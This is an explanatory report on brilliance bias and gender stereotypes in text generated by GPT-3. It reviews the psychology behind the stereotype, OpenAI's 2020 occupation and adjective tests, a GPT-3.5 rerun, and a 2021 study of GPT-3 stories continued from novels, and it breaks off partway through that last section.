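# Brilliance bias and gender stereotypes in text generated by GPT-3

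## The stereotype about brilliance, GPT-3, and how its text is audited

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a person gives it. The American company OpenAI released it in 2020. Over the next three years, several research groups had it complete sentences and write stories in large numbers, then measured how the women in the text differed from the men. OpenAI ran early tests of this kind itself, and in 2022 one group looked specifically for brilliance bias, the stereotype that exceptional intellectual ability is a male trait. Psychologists had measured this stereotype in adults and children for several years before others tested GPT-3 for it, and they still disagree about parts of it.

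### The stereotype in people

The psychology involves two beliefs that are easily confused. A brilliance stereotype associates exceptional ability with men more than with women, and also with white people and people from better-off families. A field-specific ability belief is the belief that hard work alone is not enough to succeed in a particular subject, such as mathematics or philosophy. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* (Bauer, Poddar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the damage comes from the combination. If people believe that physics takes genius and that geniuses are men, a female student may conclude that she does not belong in physics, and her teachers and classmates may treat her accordingly. Andrei Cimpian, a coauthor, did much of the original research, so the review is a case for the theory by its proponents.

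Leslie, Cimpian and two colleagues made the theory prominent with *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015). They asked academics in 30 disciplines across the United States how much success in their own field depends on raw talent that can't be taught, and compared the answers with the share of women among the field's new PhDs. Their final regression controlled for several other factors, including working hours, selectivity and whether the field was a science. It gave a standardized coefficient of –0.56, meaning that a field whose belief in talent was one standard deviation stronger had a share of women a little over half a standard deviation lower.

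Within months, the economists Ginther and Kahn (2015) objected in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*. They added scores from the GRE, the entrance test for American graduate schools, for 28 of the 30 fields. The share of women in a field correlated at –0.79 with its average mathematics score and at –0.58 with its members' belief in talent. When they added the mathematics and verbal scores and their ratio to the regression, the coefficient on belief in talent fell from –0.51 to –0.16, and to almost nothing once they gave more weight to fields with more survey respondents. They interpret this to mean that women are less likely to enter mathematical fields, and that people in those fields happen to think ability is innate.

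Cimpian and Leslie replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*. The critics' preferred models included two scores and their ratio, which carry nearly the same information, so the regressions could not separate their effects. Statisticians measure this overlap with the variance inflation factor and usually want it below 10, but it averaged more than 1,100 in these models. The overlap led to a coefficient of –17.13 on the ratio, which would mean that one standard deviation more emphasis on mathematics lowers the share of women by 17 standard deviations. Cimpian and Leslie ran 22 other models, and belief in talent predicted the share of women in all of them, with coefficients between –0.37 and –0.57.

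They are right about the overlap, but that does not fully settle the question. Ginther and Kahn also ran a model without the ratio, in which the estimate for belief in talent was –0.32 and not statistically significant. The most similar model in the reply, which weights fields by how precisely the survey measured their beliefs, gives a significant estimate of –0.40. The two estimates are close, but with only 28 fields, the choice of weights is enough to change whether the result is statistically significant.

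Fields that prize genius tend to have few women, and a third possible explanation is that women are reacting to that. In four studies with 1,680 participants, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026), in *Gender representation begets gender representation*, found that people know the gender mix of occupations well, with average guesses for 60 jobs correlating at 0.89 with the real figures. Women expected to feel more at home in jobs with more women, even jobs that stressed brilliance. Talk of brilliance still put people off, though, and in the first study it was a better predictor than the gender mix.

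Correlations across fields cannot show when the stereotype begins, so Bian, Leslie and Cimpian studied children in *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests* (2017). In the best-known task, 32 children at each age from 5 to 7 heard about a "really, really smart" person and chose who it was from photographs of two men and two women. At 5, boys and girls both mostly chose their own sex. At 6, boys chose a man 65% of the time, while girls chose a woman 48% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Girls at 6 thus no longer favored their own sex, which is a weaker result than the usual summary that six-year-old girls think men are smarter. The older girls were also less interested in a game when the researchers described it as one for really smart children.

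In *Evidence of bias against girls and women in contexts that emphasize intellectual ability* (2018), the same three researchers had 192 children pick teammates. The children tended to pick someone of their own sex first. In later picks, they chose girls 37.6% of the time for a "smart" game and 53.4% of the time for a game without that label.

Results from the photograph task have not replicated consistently. Li and Bates (2025), in *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*, repeated it in four studies with 737 children in China and the UK. In the first two, at least 60% of girls chose a woman as the smart person, about the same rate at which boys chose a man. The third matched the American result, with 42% of girls and 68% of boys choosing their own sex. In the fourth, the figures were 48% and 55%, a gap that chance could easily produce, although Li and Bates count that study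 as a confirmation because most choices went to men. They also asked children to choose a "really, really slow-minded" person, and in all four studies most boys and most girls chose a man, which is hard to explain by a simple belief that men are cleverer. In the three studies that asked about careers, children's choices of photograph were not reliably related to the jobs that interested them.

However, Bauer and colleagues cite studies that found the stereotype in seven-year-olds in South Korea and Japan, and *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype* reports that it grows stronger through primary school and reaches adult levels at about 13. The evidence for the stereotype is mixed in young children and firmer in adults, where it comes largely from an indirect test.

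That test is the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task. Words and pictures appear on a screen, and the participant sorts each one with one of two keys. Words for genius share a key with male faces in one round and with female faces in another. Someone who links genius with men will sort faster and make fewer mistakes in the first round. The other words describe a comparison trait, such as funny, creative or strong, so the result is relative to that trait. *Adults and children implicitly associate brilliance with men more than women* (Storage, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2020) reports 17 such tests on 3,618 people, including American children aged 9 and 10 and adults from 78 other countries. Participants associated "brilliant" with men more than they did five of the six comparison traits. The exception was "strong", which they associated with men even more.

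When asked directly, the participants disagreed that men are more brilliant, and in one of the studies they associated being "super smart" more with women, according to New York University's announcement, *Men more likely than women to be seen as brilliant* (2020). The researchers attributed the gap between these answers and the key-press results to people's reluctance to admit to stereotypes. A fast key press might also reflect an association that a person has often encountered but does not believe. The difference between encountering an association and believing it matters less for a language model, because it learns from associations in text.

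The stereotype about brilliance does appear in ordinary writing. Before the sorting tests, Daniel Storage and colleagues had studied student reviews on RateMyProfessors. Storage reports in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that, in every academic field, students used "brilliant" and "genius" more often for male professors than for female ones, but used "excellent" and "amazing" equally often for both.

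### How GPT-3 produces text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web pages, books and Wikipedia. During training, the model repeatedly assigned a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. An automatic procedure then adjusted the model's 175 billion parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training included no explicit lessons about women or men, but if "he" follows "the genius" more often than "she" does in the training text, giving "he" a higher probability improves the model's predictions, so the procedure adjusts the parameters to do that.

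The prompt is the text a user supplies, and the completion is the text the model produces in response. Software generates the completion by sampling, which means drawing one word at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the prompt, and repeating the step with the longer text. Because the same prompt gives a different completion each time, a single story is only anecdotal evidence, and researchers need many completions.

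A setting called temperature controls how closely the draws follow the probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose only two words can follow a prompt, "he" at 60% and "she" at 40%. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow those figures. At 0.5, "he" rises to 69%, and at 0.1 to 98%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "he" approaches 100%. Two researchers could therefore test the same model at different temperatures, and one could report that it makes the character male 60% of the time while the other reports that it always does.

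Two versions of GPT-3 matter here. The original, which OpenAI sold as davinci, only continues text. Given "Write a story about a genius", it may well add a second homework question, because such lines are often followed by another on web pages. In 2022 OpenAI offered text-davinci-002, which it had trained further on instructions paired with responses that people had written or rated highly. This version responds to the same line by writing the story. Its output is influenced by those people's preferences as well as by the web pages and books used in training, so a result for one version may not hold for the other. OpenAI withdrew both in January 2024.

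### Four choices in any audit

An audit tests a model by sending it a planned set of prompts and measuring patterns across many outputs. A very small audit might use two prompts, "Emma is a genius" and "Noah is a genius", and collect a few hundred completions of each. Even an audit this small involves four choices, each of which changes what the result can mean.

The first is what the prompts contain. Both prompts already state that the character is a genius, so the audit cannot show whether the model links genius with men. It can only show what else the model adds when the genius is a woman. To test the link itself, a researcher would reverse the prompt, giving the model "The genius was a" and comparing the probabilities of "woman" and "man". The Emma and Noah prompts are used to estimate P(words | genius, gender), while the reversed prompt is used to estimate P(gender | genius). A model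 could show a gender bias in one of these and not the other. The children's photograph task is like the reversed prompt because it tells children that a person is smart and asks for the person's sex.

Wording also matters, because "Emma is a genius" might trigger a stock phrase that "Emma is exceptionally intelligent" does not. Researchers guard against this by running many names and synonyms through templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot to fill.

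Prompts can also differ in how they introduce gender. A first name is natural, but names like Emma and Noah also suggest a certain age and, to many American readers, white families. That could change the result, since Bauer and colleagues report that American six-year-olds see white men as more brilliant than white women, but Black women as more brilliant than Black men. A noun, as in "The woman is a genius", avoids these associations but sounds odd, because people seldom write such a sentence unless her being a woman is the point. "She is a genius" is plainer, though it gives the model little to build a character from. The last option is a prompt such as "My neighbor is a genius", which leaves gender to the model and shows how often it makes the genius a man. This gives researchers less control, since stories about women may then come mostly from some prompts and stories about men from others.

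The third choice is what to measure. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can compare those for "she" and "he" without generating any stories. Generated stories have to be scored, often with a lexicon, which is a list of words that people have rated or grouped. Suppose the lexicon lists words about appearance, and take two made-up completions, one saying that Noah built a computer at nine and the other that Emma was as beautiful as she was clever. The first scores zero and the second scores one. A lexicon is easy to apply and gives repeatable results, but it ignores context, so a story in which Emma finds a beautiful proof also scores one.

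Researchers can also use the log-odds ratio to find which words distinguish the two sets of stories, without starting from a word list. If "beautiful" makes up 4 of every 10,000 words about Emma and 1 of every 10,000 about Noah, the odds ratio is about 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A word that appears once for Emma and never for Noah would get an infinite score, so researchers adjust the measure for rare words.

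The fourth choice, the comparison, probably matters most in deciding whether a number counts as bias. Comparing Emma with Noah shows whether the model treats the two alike. But suppose Emma's stories mention looks twice as often as Noah's, and the gap is just as wide after "Emma is a neighbor" and "Noah is a neighbor". Then the gap reflects a general pattern in how the model writes about women and has nothing to do with brilliance. To show brilliance bias specifically, an audit needs that second pair of prompts, just as Storage and colleagues needed "funny" and "creative" for comparison and the study of student reviews needed "excellent".

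Researchers can also compare the model's output with outside sources. They can compare its stories with published fiction, to see whether it copies a slant or exaggerates it, or compare the occupations it gives characters with employment statistics. By the second standard, much of a model's slant may be excusable. Most engineers are men, so a model that usually writes "he" after "the engineer" may be reflecting the workforce, as the participants in the study by Lourenco and colleagues may have been. No such statistics exist for genius. Bauer and colleagues hold that there is no solid evidence that any social group has more potential for brilliance than another, which would make an even split the natural standard.

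### Stereotypes that read as praise

Fairness researchers distinguish representational harm, which lies in how a group is portrayed, from the harm of denying its members a job, a loan or another good. A generated story that calls Emma beautiful as well as clever doesn't deny anyone a job, but repeated portrayals could still do representational harm. If stories keep showing men making discoveries and describing women by their good looks, readers, including children, may come to expect this.

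That inference is reasonable, but the psychological research supports only part of it. Adults hold the stereotype, and some studies find it in young children, but it is much less clear where children get it. *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype* names parents as one possible source, and Storage says in his article for SPSP that the sources need more research. None of the experiments described here tested whether reading stories changes children's beliefs about who is brilliant.

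A stereotype of this sort also gets past the usual safeguards. Companies commonly screen a model's output with a filter that scores text for insults, slurs, threats or sexual content. "Emma is a genius, and the kindest girl in her class" is a compliment and contains none of these. This report uses "gender preconception" to mean a stereotyped assumption about women or men that appears in text without being hostile or offensive. The student reviews contained many of these. A professor whose students call her excellent has no complaint about any single review, and she would have to read her male colleagues' reviews to notice which word was missing from hers.

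A more sensitive filter would not solve this, because the bias shows only when someone generates many stories about each character and compares the counts. For example, 300 of 1,000 stories about Emma might mention her looks, while only 100 of 1,000 about Noah mention his. Each of the 300 is harmless on its own, so a careful human editor who read them one by one would pass them all.

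## OpenAI's own tests in 2020: occupations, competence and adjectives

OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 included tests for gender bias. They take up little more than a page, and OpenAI called them preliminary. One test compared the probabilities of male and female words after the name of an occupation, and another counted the adjectives that the model produced after "he" and "she". One version of the occupation test added the word "competent", which is close to the subject of brilliance, though neither test was about brilliance itself.

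### The occupation test

OpenAI tested 388 occupations with the prompt "The {occupation} was a". For each prompt, such as "The detective was a", the researchers compared the probability GPT-3 gave to words that indicate a man, such as "man" and "male", with the probability it gave to words that indicate a woman, such as "woman" and "female", which did not require generating any text. The male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations.

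Some of the heavily male-leaning jobs require a lot of education, such as legislator, banker and professor emeritus, while others involve hard physical work, such as mason and millwright. Midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper leaned female. A stereotype about brilliance would not produce this pattern by itself, since few people associate masonry with brilliance. It looks more like a rough picture of who has traditionally done each job. Grammar may also have contributed to the result for "professor emeritus", because "emeritus" is a masculine form and some universities call a retired female professor "emerita".

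The 83% counts a job that leans male by 51 to 49 the same as one that leans male by 99 to 1. To measure the size of the lean, OpenAI calculated an average, the occupation bias score:

score = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(female | context) / P(male | context) ]

Here n is the number of occupations, the sum runs over all of them, and the context is the prompt with the occupation filled in. Suppose that after "The detective was a" the model gives male words a probability of 3% and female words 1%, with the other 96% going to words like "former" and "tall". The ratio of female to male is 1/3, and its natural logarithm is –1.10. Probabilities of 30% and 10% would give the same result, so the score does not depend on how often the model mentions gender.

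The logarithm makes the measure symmetrical. A job that leans male by three to one scores –1.10, a job that leans female by three to one scores +1.10, and the two average to zero. Without the logarithm, the two jobs would score 1/3 and 3 and average 1.67, which would wrongly make the model appear to favor women.

For the plain prompt, the score was –1.11. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention in the field, male words were on average about three times as likely as female ones, because e to the power 1.11 is about 3.0. This average is a geometric mean, so a job that leans male by nine to one and a job with an even split average out to three to one.

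The average of –1.11 could come from very different patterns. If women were on average three times as likely as men in the 17% of occupations that did not lean male, men must have been about 4.8 times as likely as women in the other 83%. If the first figure were 20, the second would be about seven. OpenAI published no scores for individual occupations, so readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth. The average also gives every occupation equal weight, so millwright counts as much as nurse, although there are far more nurses.

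*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) argues that a bias measure has no clear meaning until its users state what would count as no bias. OpenAI's score is zero when the gender split is even, so any lean toward one gender counts as bias, including one that matches the gender split in the workforce.

GPT-3 might also favor male words whatever the sentence is about. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, had already proposed a correction for this, using BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. To test the word "programmer", they divided the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer" by its probability when "programmer" was blank too. They did the same for "she" and compared the logarithms of the two results to isolate the effect of "programmer". After this correction, 88.5% of the job titles in a public salary file still leaned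 male. OpenAI made no such correction, so its –1.11 combines GPT-3's associations with particular jobs and any general preference for words like "man".

### What the word "competent" changed

OpenAI repeated the test with "The competent {occupation} was a" and "The incompetent {occupation} was a". The average score was –2.14 for "competent" and –1.15 for "incompetent". For a job with the average score on each prompt, female words would get 11% of the probability given to gendered words after "competent" and 24% after "incompetent", compared with 25% after the plain prompt.

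The "competent" result anticipates the later work on brilliance because the prompt states the ability and the model fills in the gender, much as in the children's photograph task. It is also better evidence of a stereotype than the 83%. The jobs are the same with and without the adjective, so the makeup of the workforce cannot easily explain the difference between the scores. A general preference for male words affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The remaining shift of –1.03 means that adding "competent" multiplied the odds of a male word by 2.8.

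Adding "competent" to the prompt made GPT-3 more likely to describe the person as a man, while "incompetent" moved the score only 0.04 toward men. The second result helps to rule out the possibility that any comment on a person's ability makes male words more likely. But if GPT-3 simply associated men with greater ability than women, "incompetent" should have moved the score toward women. Similarly, most children in Li and Bates's study chose a man as the slow-minded person. In BERT, Kurita and colleagues found that 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative traits leaned male.

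Competence means doing a job properly, which falls well short of brilliance. The psychological theory is about talent that can't be taught, whereas people mostly become competent through training. In the reviews that Storage and colleagues studied, students used "brilliant" and "genius" more often for men than for women, but not "excellent". The male lean for "competent" might therefore mean that GPT-3's stereotype was broader than those students' and extended to ordinary professional ability.

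The effect of "competent" might also have little to do with ability, because the word can suggest authority. In law, for example, a competent court is one with the power to hear a case. OpenAI reported results only for "competent" and "incompetent", so separating these meanings would require testing more adjectives, such as "brilliant", "hardworking" and "friendly". If "friendly" moved the score as far as "competent" did, the finding would be about praise in general.

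The averages also don't show how many jobs shifted. According to OpenAI, "competent" made a majority of the occupations lean further toward men. If that majority was 60% and the rest did not move, the odds of a male word rose about 5.6-fold in the jobs that shifted. Which jobs shifted would matter, because a shift among professors and mathematicians would fit the theory about brilliance much better than a shift among masons and housekeepers.

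### The rerun on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same three prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model built for chat, and got very different results. All three occupation bias scores were positive, meaning the model leaned female. The test was one of the small experiments they used to illustrate ways of measuring bias in their survey, *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*.

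| Prompt | GPT-3 (davinci) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| "The {occupation} was a" | –1.11 (male words 3.0 times as likely) | 0.905 (female words 2.5 times as likely) |
| "The competent {occupation} was a" | –2.14 (male words 8.5 times as likely) | 0.638 (female words 1.9 times as likely) |
| "The incompetent {occupation} was a" | –1.15 (male words 3.2 times as likely) | 0.014 (about even) |

With no adjective, the model favored female words by 2.5 to one. Adding "incompetent" removed nearly all of that lead, a 2.4-fold shift toward men. Palikhe and colleagues interpret the resulting score as a sign of fairness because it is close to zero, but that is hard to accept, since the model associated the occupations with men more when "incompetent" was added. "Competent" also shifted the odds toward men, but only 1.3-fold, compared with 2.8-fold in GPT-3. On these figures, the link between competence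 and men had become much weaker but had not reversed.

An average near zero can also result from opposite extremes. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) had four chat models write about people in various jobs. In the texts by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, men made up at most 5% of nurses, receptionists, interior designers and cashiers, and at least 95% of butchers, farmers, cab drivers and firefighters. Averaged over those eight jobs, the model would look balanced.

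The sizes of the two results, –1.11 in the original and 0.905 in the rerun, are also hard to compare because the rerun used different jobs as well as a different model. Its job titles came from a 2017 salary file on the US government's open-data site. The different jobs are unlikely to explain the whole reversal, since titles from what appears to be the same file leaned heavily male in BERT.

A bigger problem is that the survey's researchers do not explain how they obtained the probabilities. A chat model replies to a message instead of continuing it as GPT-3 does. If a user sends "The accountant was a", the model might start a new sentence or ask what the user wants, so the first word of its reply may not complete the prompt. OpenAI's service has also restricted access to probabilities for all but the few most likely tokens, which may not include "man" and "woman". The researchers could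 instead have counted words in generated replies, but then any job with no male words would have an infinite score unless they adjusted for it, and the choice of adjustment would affect the average.

The lean toward women is plausible, because most of the models in *LLM Bias Evaluation* also portrayed lawyers and chief executives as women at rates far above women's share of those jobs in the United States. The exact scores are much less certain, and so is the comparison between "competent" and "incompetent", which depends on them.

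An audit can ask a question instead of giving the model a sentence to finish. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) includes the prompt "What gender do you imagine for this [JOB]?" But a direct question can get a guarded answer. When Palikhe and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether one gender had more of some ability than the other, it nearly always answered "No", which gave it a bias score of zero. The people who took the sorting tests about brilliance also denied the stereotype when asked directly.

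### The adjective test

In its other test, OpenAI specified a gender in the prompt and had GPT-3 complete the description. The prompts included "He was very" and "He would be described as", along with the same openings for "she". This time the researchers generated text, with 800 outputs of about 50 tokens for each prompt, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Top-p limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) treat measures based on probabilities and measures based on generated text as separate types. OpenAI's two tests are an early example of each on GPT-3.

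The researchers looked for words that appeared at a higher rate with one pronoun than with the other. They used a program that labels parts of speech to pick out the adjectives and adverbs among the 100 most skewed words, and published a top ten for each gender. The list for women includes "beautiful", which appeared 158 times, "gorgeous" (28), "bubbly" (12), "naughty" (12) and "petite" (10). The list for men includes "personable" (22), "large" (16), "lazy" (14), "fantastic" (13) and "eccentric" (13). OpenAI concluded that GPT-3 described women more often by their appearance and men with a wider range of adjectives.

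The first half of that conclusion has much better support than the second. Words in the full set for women appeared 23.9 times on average, and "beautiful" appeared more than six times as often. If OpenAI used only the four prompts it quotes, there were 1,600 outputs about women, and "beautiful" appeared about once for every ten. Most of the other counts are small. Eight of the ten words listed for women and nine of the ten for men appeared less often than the average for their set, so some of them could be on the lists by chance. The labeling program also made mistakes, since the top tens include "protect", "survive" and "sucked", none of which is an adjective or an adverb.

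The published counts cover only one side of each comparison. OpenAI reported 158 uses of "beautiful" for women but not the number for men, so readers cannot calculate an odds ratio. The counts also ignore context, as a lexicon does, so "She was very plain, not beautiful at all" would count as a use of "beautiful" for women.

No word for intellect, such as "smart", "intelligent" or "brilliant", appears in either top ten. The lists contain only the most skewed words, so "intelligent" could have been common for both genders, or moderately more common for men, without making either list. The prompts were also poorly suited to eliciting words for brilliance. "Genius" is normally a noun and does not fit after "He was very", and writers seldom put "very" before "brilliant" because it is already an extreme word. When Palikhe and colleagues tried the four prompts on Meta's LLaMA-2, with only 100 outputs,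 "intelligent" appeared among the words for "he", while "she" was more often "strong", "determined" and "confident".

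## The 2021 study of stories continued from novels

OpenAI's adjective test produced snippets of about 50 tokens, too short for a character to do much. A year later, Lucy and Bamman, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had GPT-3 write stories of about 1,500 tokens by continuing sentences from published novels. In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (2021), they compared what happened in stories with female and male leads, and scored how the text described each lead's appearance, intellect and power.

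### Sentences from 402 novels

The novels are contemporary fiction in English: bestsellers, Pulitzer Prize winners, books by Black authors and books from outside the United States and Britain. The researchers found the main characters with BookNLP, a program that tracks the people in a novel. A main character had to be among the 2% mentioned most often in the book and have at least 50 mentions, which gave 2,154 characters. For each one, the researchers randomly picked 10 sentences of narration that named only one character and contained no gendered pronoun such as "he" or "her".

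The davinci model continued each sentence five times, at a temperature of 0.9 and with a limit of 1,800 tokens, producing 107,700 stories with more than 161 million tokens in all. Sampling at this temperature stays close to the model's own probabilities.

For comparison, the researchers took the passage that follows each sentence in the novel and cut it to the average length of GPT-3's stories from that sentence. Each opening therefore has one continuation by a novelist and five by the model. This is a fairer comparison than one with fiction in general, because all the continuations start with the same character in the same situation.

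The comparison would mean little if GPT-3 had memorized the novels and was reciting them. Bamman's group later tested two newer OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, for memorization (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023, *Speak, Memory*). They blanked out a character's name in passages from 571 works of fiction and asked the models to supply it. GPT-4 was right 76% of the time for the first Harry Potter book. But ChatGPT was right only 0.9% to 1.6% of the time (always answering "Mary" would have scored 0.6%) for bestsellers, Pulitzer nominees, novels by Black authors and fiction from outside the United States and Britain. GPT-3 was not tested, but the 2021 study used these same kinds of books, so recitation probably explains few of GPT-3's stories.

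### Working out a character's gender

Since the prompts leave gender open, the researchers had to infer it from the text. A program linked each character's name to the pronouns that refer to it. The researchers labeled a character female if at least 75% of those pronouns were forms of "she", and male if at least 75% were forms of "he". They did not require 100% because such programs make mistakes. They labeled each generated story separately, because GPT-3 can make the same character a man in one story and a woman in the next. In their example, GPT-3 continued a sentence about Douloti, a character from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*, once with "he" and once with "she".

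Of the 734,560 characters the researchers found, 48.3% had no pronouns. For these, they looked for titles such as "Mrs." and then checked the name in US birth records from 1990 to 2019, assigning a gender if at least 90% of babies with that name were of that gender. Most main characters were labeled by their pronouns, so titles and names mattered more for minor characters.

Characters with mixed pronouns, or with "they", do not fit either label, and the researchers could not tell whether a mixture reflected a character's gender or a mistake by the program. American birth records are also a poor guide to the gender of names in novels from other countries. First-person narrators are hard to label too, because "I" has no gender. A later audit, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), relied on names instead of pronouns, partly because of first-person stories and partly because it is hard to tell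 whether "she" refers to the lead when a story has several characters.

The programs used for the pronoun step, which link pronouns to names, can have gender biases of their own, as Lucy and Bamman acknowledge. If such a program links "she" more readily to a character who is cooking than to one who is commanding troops, some of the stereotype measured in the stories comes from the labeling.

By these labels, male characters outnumbered female ones both in GPT-3's stories and in the novels. The gap was slightly smaller when the lead was female. (This did not hold for every later model: *Experimental Narratives* (2023) found more female characters in stories by GPT-4.)

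### Matched stories

Comparing all the stories about women with all the stories about men would mix differences introduced by GPT-3 with differences already in the novels. Suppose one novel supplies the sentence "Anna rocked the baby" and another "Novak loaded the rifle". Whatever GPT-3 associates with women and men, it will probably write about family after the first and war after the second because of what the prompts describe.

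Lucy and Bamman therefore repeated their analyses on 7,334 matched stories. Both stories in a pair continue the same sentence, but the lead has female pronouns in one and male pronouns in the other, so the prompt cannot explain any difference between them. They left out stories in which only a name indicated the lead's gender.

Matching also changes which characters are in the sample, because a pair exists only if GPT-3 produced both genders in five attempts. If GPT-3 makes a lead female half the time, the chance of getting a pair is 94%. The chance falls to 41% if it makes her female 10% of the time, and to about 5% at 1%. The matched set must therefore contain many surnames and other names whose gender is unclear from the sentence, and few clearly gendered names like Emma and Noah. The results may not apply to characters whose names make their gender clear.

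### What the stories were about

The researchers identified the stories' subjects with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which represents each text as a mixture of topics, such as 5% one topic and 3% another. The user chooses the number of topics, in this case 50, and then names each one based on its most probable words. The researchers removed characters' names beforehand because the names might otherwise have produced a topic based on the cast of one novel.

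For each topic t, they then calculated

ΔT(t) = P(t | F) − P(t | M)

where P(t | F) is the topic's average share in stories with a female lead and P(t | M) is its average share in stories with a male lead. If family made up 3% of the first group and 2% of the second, the difference would be 0.01. The six topics with the largest differences were these:

| Topic | Some of its most probable words | All GPT-3 stories | Matched stories |
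|---|---|---|---|
| Life | really, time, want, going, feel | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Family | baby, little, sister, child, girl | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Appearance | woman, girl, hair, face, eyes | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Politics | people, country, government, president | –0.008 | –0.003 |
| War | men, war, soldiers, general, enemy | –0.008 | –0.006 |
| Machines | plane, ship, pilot, computer | –0.008 | –0.004 |

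All of these differences are statistically significant, but with so many stories, even fairly small differences can be. If the tests treated each story as a separate observation, they also overstate the certainty, because up to 50 stories share a lead character.

The sizes of the gaps are more informative. The shares of all 50 topics in a story add up to 1, so the average topic has a share of 0.02. The family gap across all stories is 0.014, or 70% of that average. In the matched stories it halves to 0.007, about a third of the average share. In a story of 1,500 tokens, this comes to about ten words at most. A reader could hardly notice it in one story, though it would add up over thousands. The published results do not include each topic's own share, so it is impossible to calculate what percentage more family material the stories about women contain.

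When the opening sentences are the same, about half of the family gap and more than half of the politics gap disappear, but the appearance gap hardly changes. Some of the shrinkage could come from the characters' names, because the matched leads have less clearly gendered ones, and GPT-3 might write more family scenes after "Emma" than after a surname followed by "she". The comparison therefore may not fully separate the effect of the novelists' sentences from that of GPT-3.

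The vocabulary of the topics also inflates some of the gaps. "Woman" and "girl" are the two most probable words in the appearance topic, "girl" and "sister" rank high in the family topic, and "men" ranks first in the war topic. A story about a woman will use the word "woman" more often, even if it never describes her appearance. The politics and machines topics have less of this problem, and their matched gaps are smaller, at 0.003 and 0.004.

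Lucy and Bamman also report that the differences in the matched stories correlate at 0.91 with those in all the stories. The same topics therefore lean the same way, but the correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps and would be just as high if every gap had shrunk by half. The differences in GPT-3's stories correlate at 0.84 with those in the novels. Some of that agreement is inevitable, since both sets begin with the same sentences. The study gives good evidence that GPT-3 reproduced the slant of published fiction, but little evidence that it exaggerated that slant.

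The researchers also tested prompts that were already about a gendered topic, using sentences in which the topic model assigned more than 15% to family or to politics. On average, the story stayed with family more after a family prompt if the lead was female, and was somewhat more political after a politics prompt if the lead was male.

### Appearance, intellect and power

A topic describes a whole story, so the female lead of a war story might command an army or wait at home. To study the leads themselves, the researchers used a grammar program to collect the adjectives and verbs attached to each lead's name and pronouns. From "Maria was tired, but she commanded the guards to leave", it would collect "tired" and "command".

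The researchers scored these words by measuring how similar each one was to the words in lexicons for appearance, intellect and power. The appearance lexicon has 201 words and the intellect lexicon has 98. Power has two lexicons, one with 113 words for strength and dominance and one with 141 words for weakness, dependence, submission and fear. The researchers didn't just count matches because that would have given too much weight to common words such as "want" and missed related words that were not on a list.

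To turn words into numbers, the study ran word2vec on the stories and novels. This program gives each word a vector, which is a list of 100 numbers, and words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and –1 if they point in opposite directions. A word's appearance score is its average cosine similarity to the words in the appearance lexicon, and its intellect score is calculated the same way.

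For power this would fail, because opposites turn up in similar surroundings. People write "he felt strong" and "he felt weak" in much the same contexts, so the two words have similar vectors. The solution came from An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, who compare a word with the difference between two opposite groups of words:

S(x) = cos( x, (1/|A|) Σ a − (1/|B|) Σ b )

Here x is the vector of the word to score, A is the set of strong words, and B is the set of weak words. The formula averages the vectors in each set and subtracts the weak average from the strong one. This gives an axis from weak to strong, and the score is positive if x points toward the strong end.

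An invented example with two numbers per word shows why the subtraction helps. If "strong" is (3, 1) and "weak" is (3, –1), their cosine similarity is 0.8, although they are opposites. If "command" is (2, 1) and "tremble" is (2, –1), their similarities to "strong" are 0.99 and 0.71, so both look like strong words. Subtracting "weak" from "strong" removes what the two have in common and leaves the axis (0, 2). The cosine similarity to this axis is 0.45 for "command" and –0.45 for "tremble".

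The researchers put all three scores on a common scale, in standard deviations from the average word, and averaged each one separately for female and male characters. Female characters scored higher on appearance and lower on power. Both differences appeared in the novels, the full set of GPT-3 stories and the matched stories. Characters in the novels scored higher on power and intellect than GPT-3's characters of either gender, but the gaps between women and men were similar in the novels and GPT-3's stories.

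Female characters usually had the highest intellect scores. In the matched stories, the difference between women and men was not statistically significant, and the researchers suggest that this attribute depends more on the rest of the story than on gender. These results are only weak evidence against brilliance bias in GPT-3, because an intellect score is a poor test of it. The researchers collected only adjectives and verbs, so "She was a genius" would add nothing to a character's score. Their lexicon also combines word categories that contain the word "intellectual", and these may have more to do with study and ideas than with exceptional talent.

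The intellect score is also technically weaker than the power score. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, checked both kinds of score against people's ratings of how dominant various words are. Scores from an axis correlated with the ratings at 0.76, and scores from plain similarity, the method behind the intellect and appearance results, at only 0.34. (In the stories they collected from GPT-3.5, female leads scored slightly lower on intellect than male leads.)

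### What is in the lexicons

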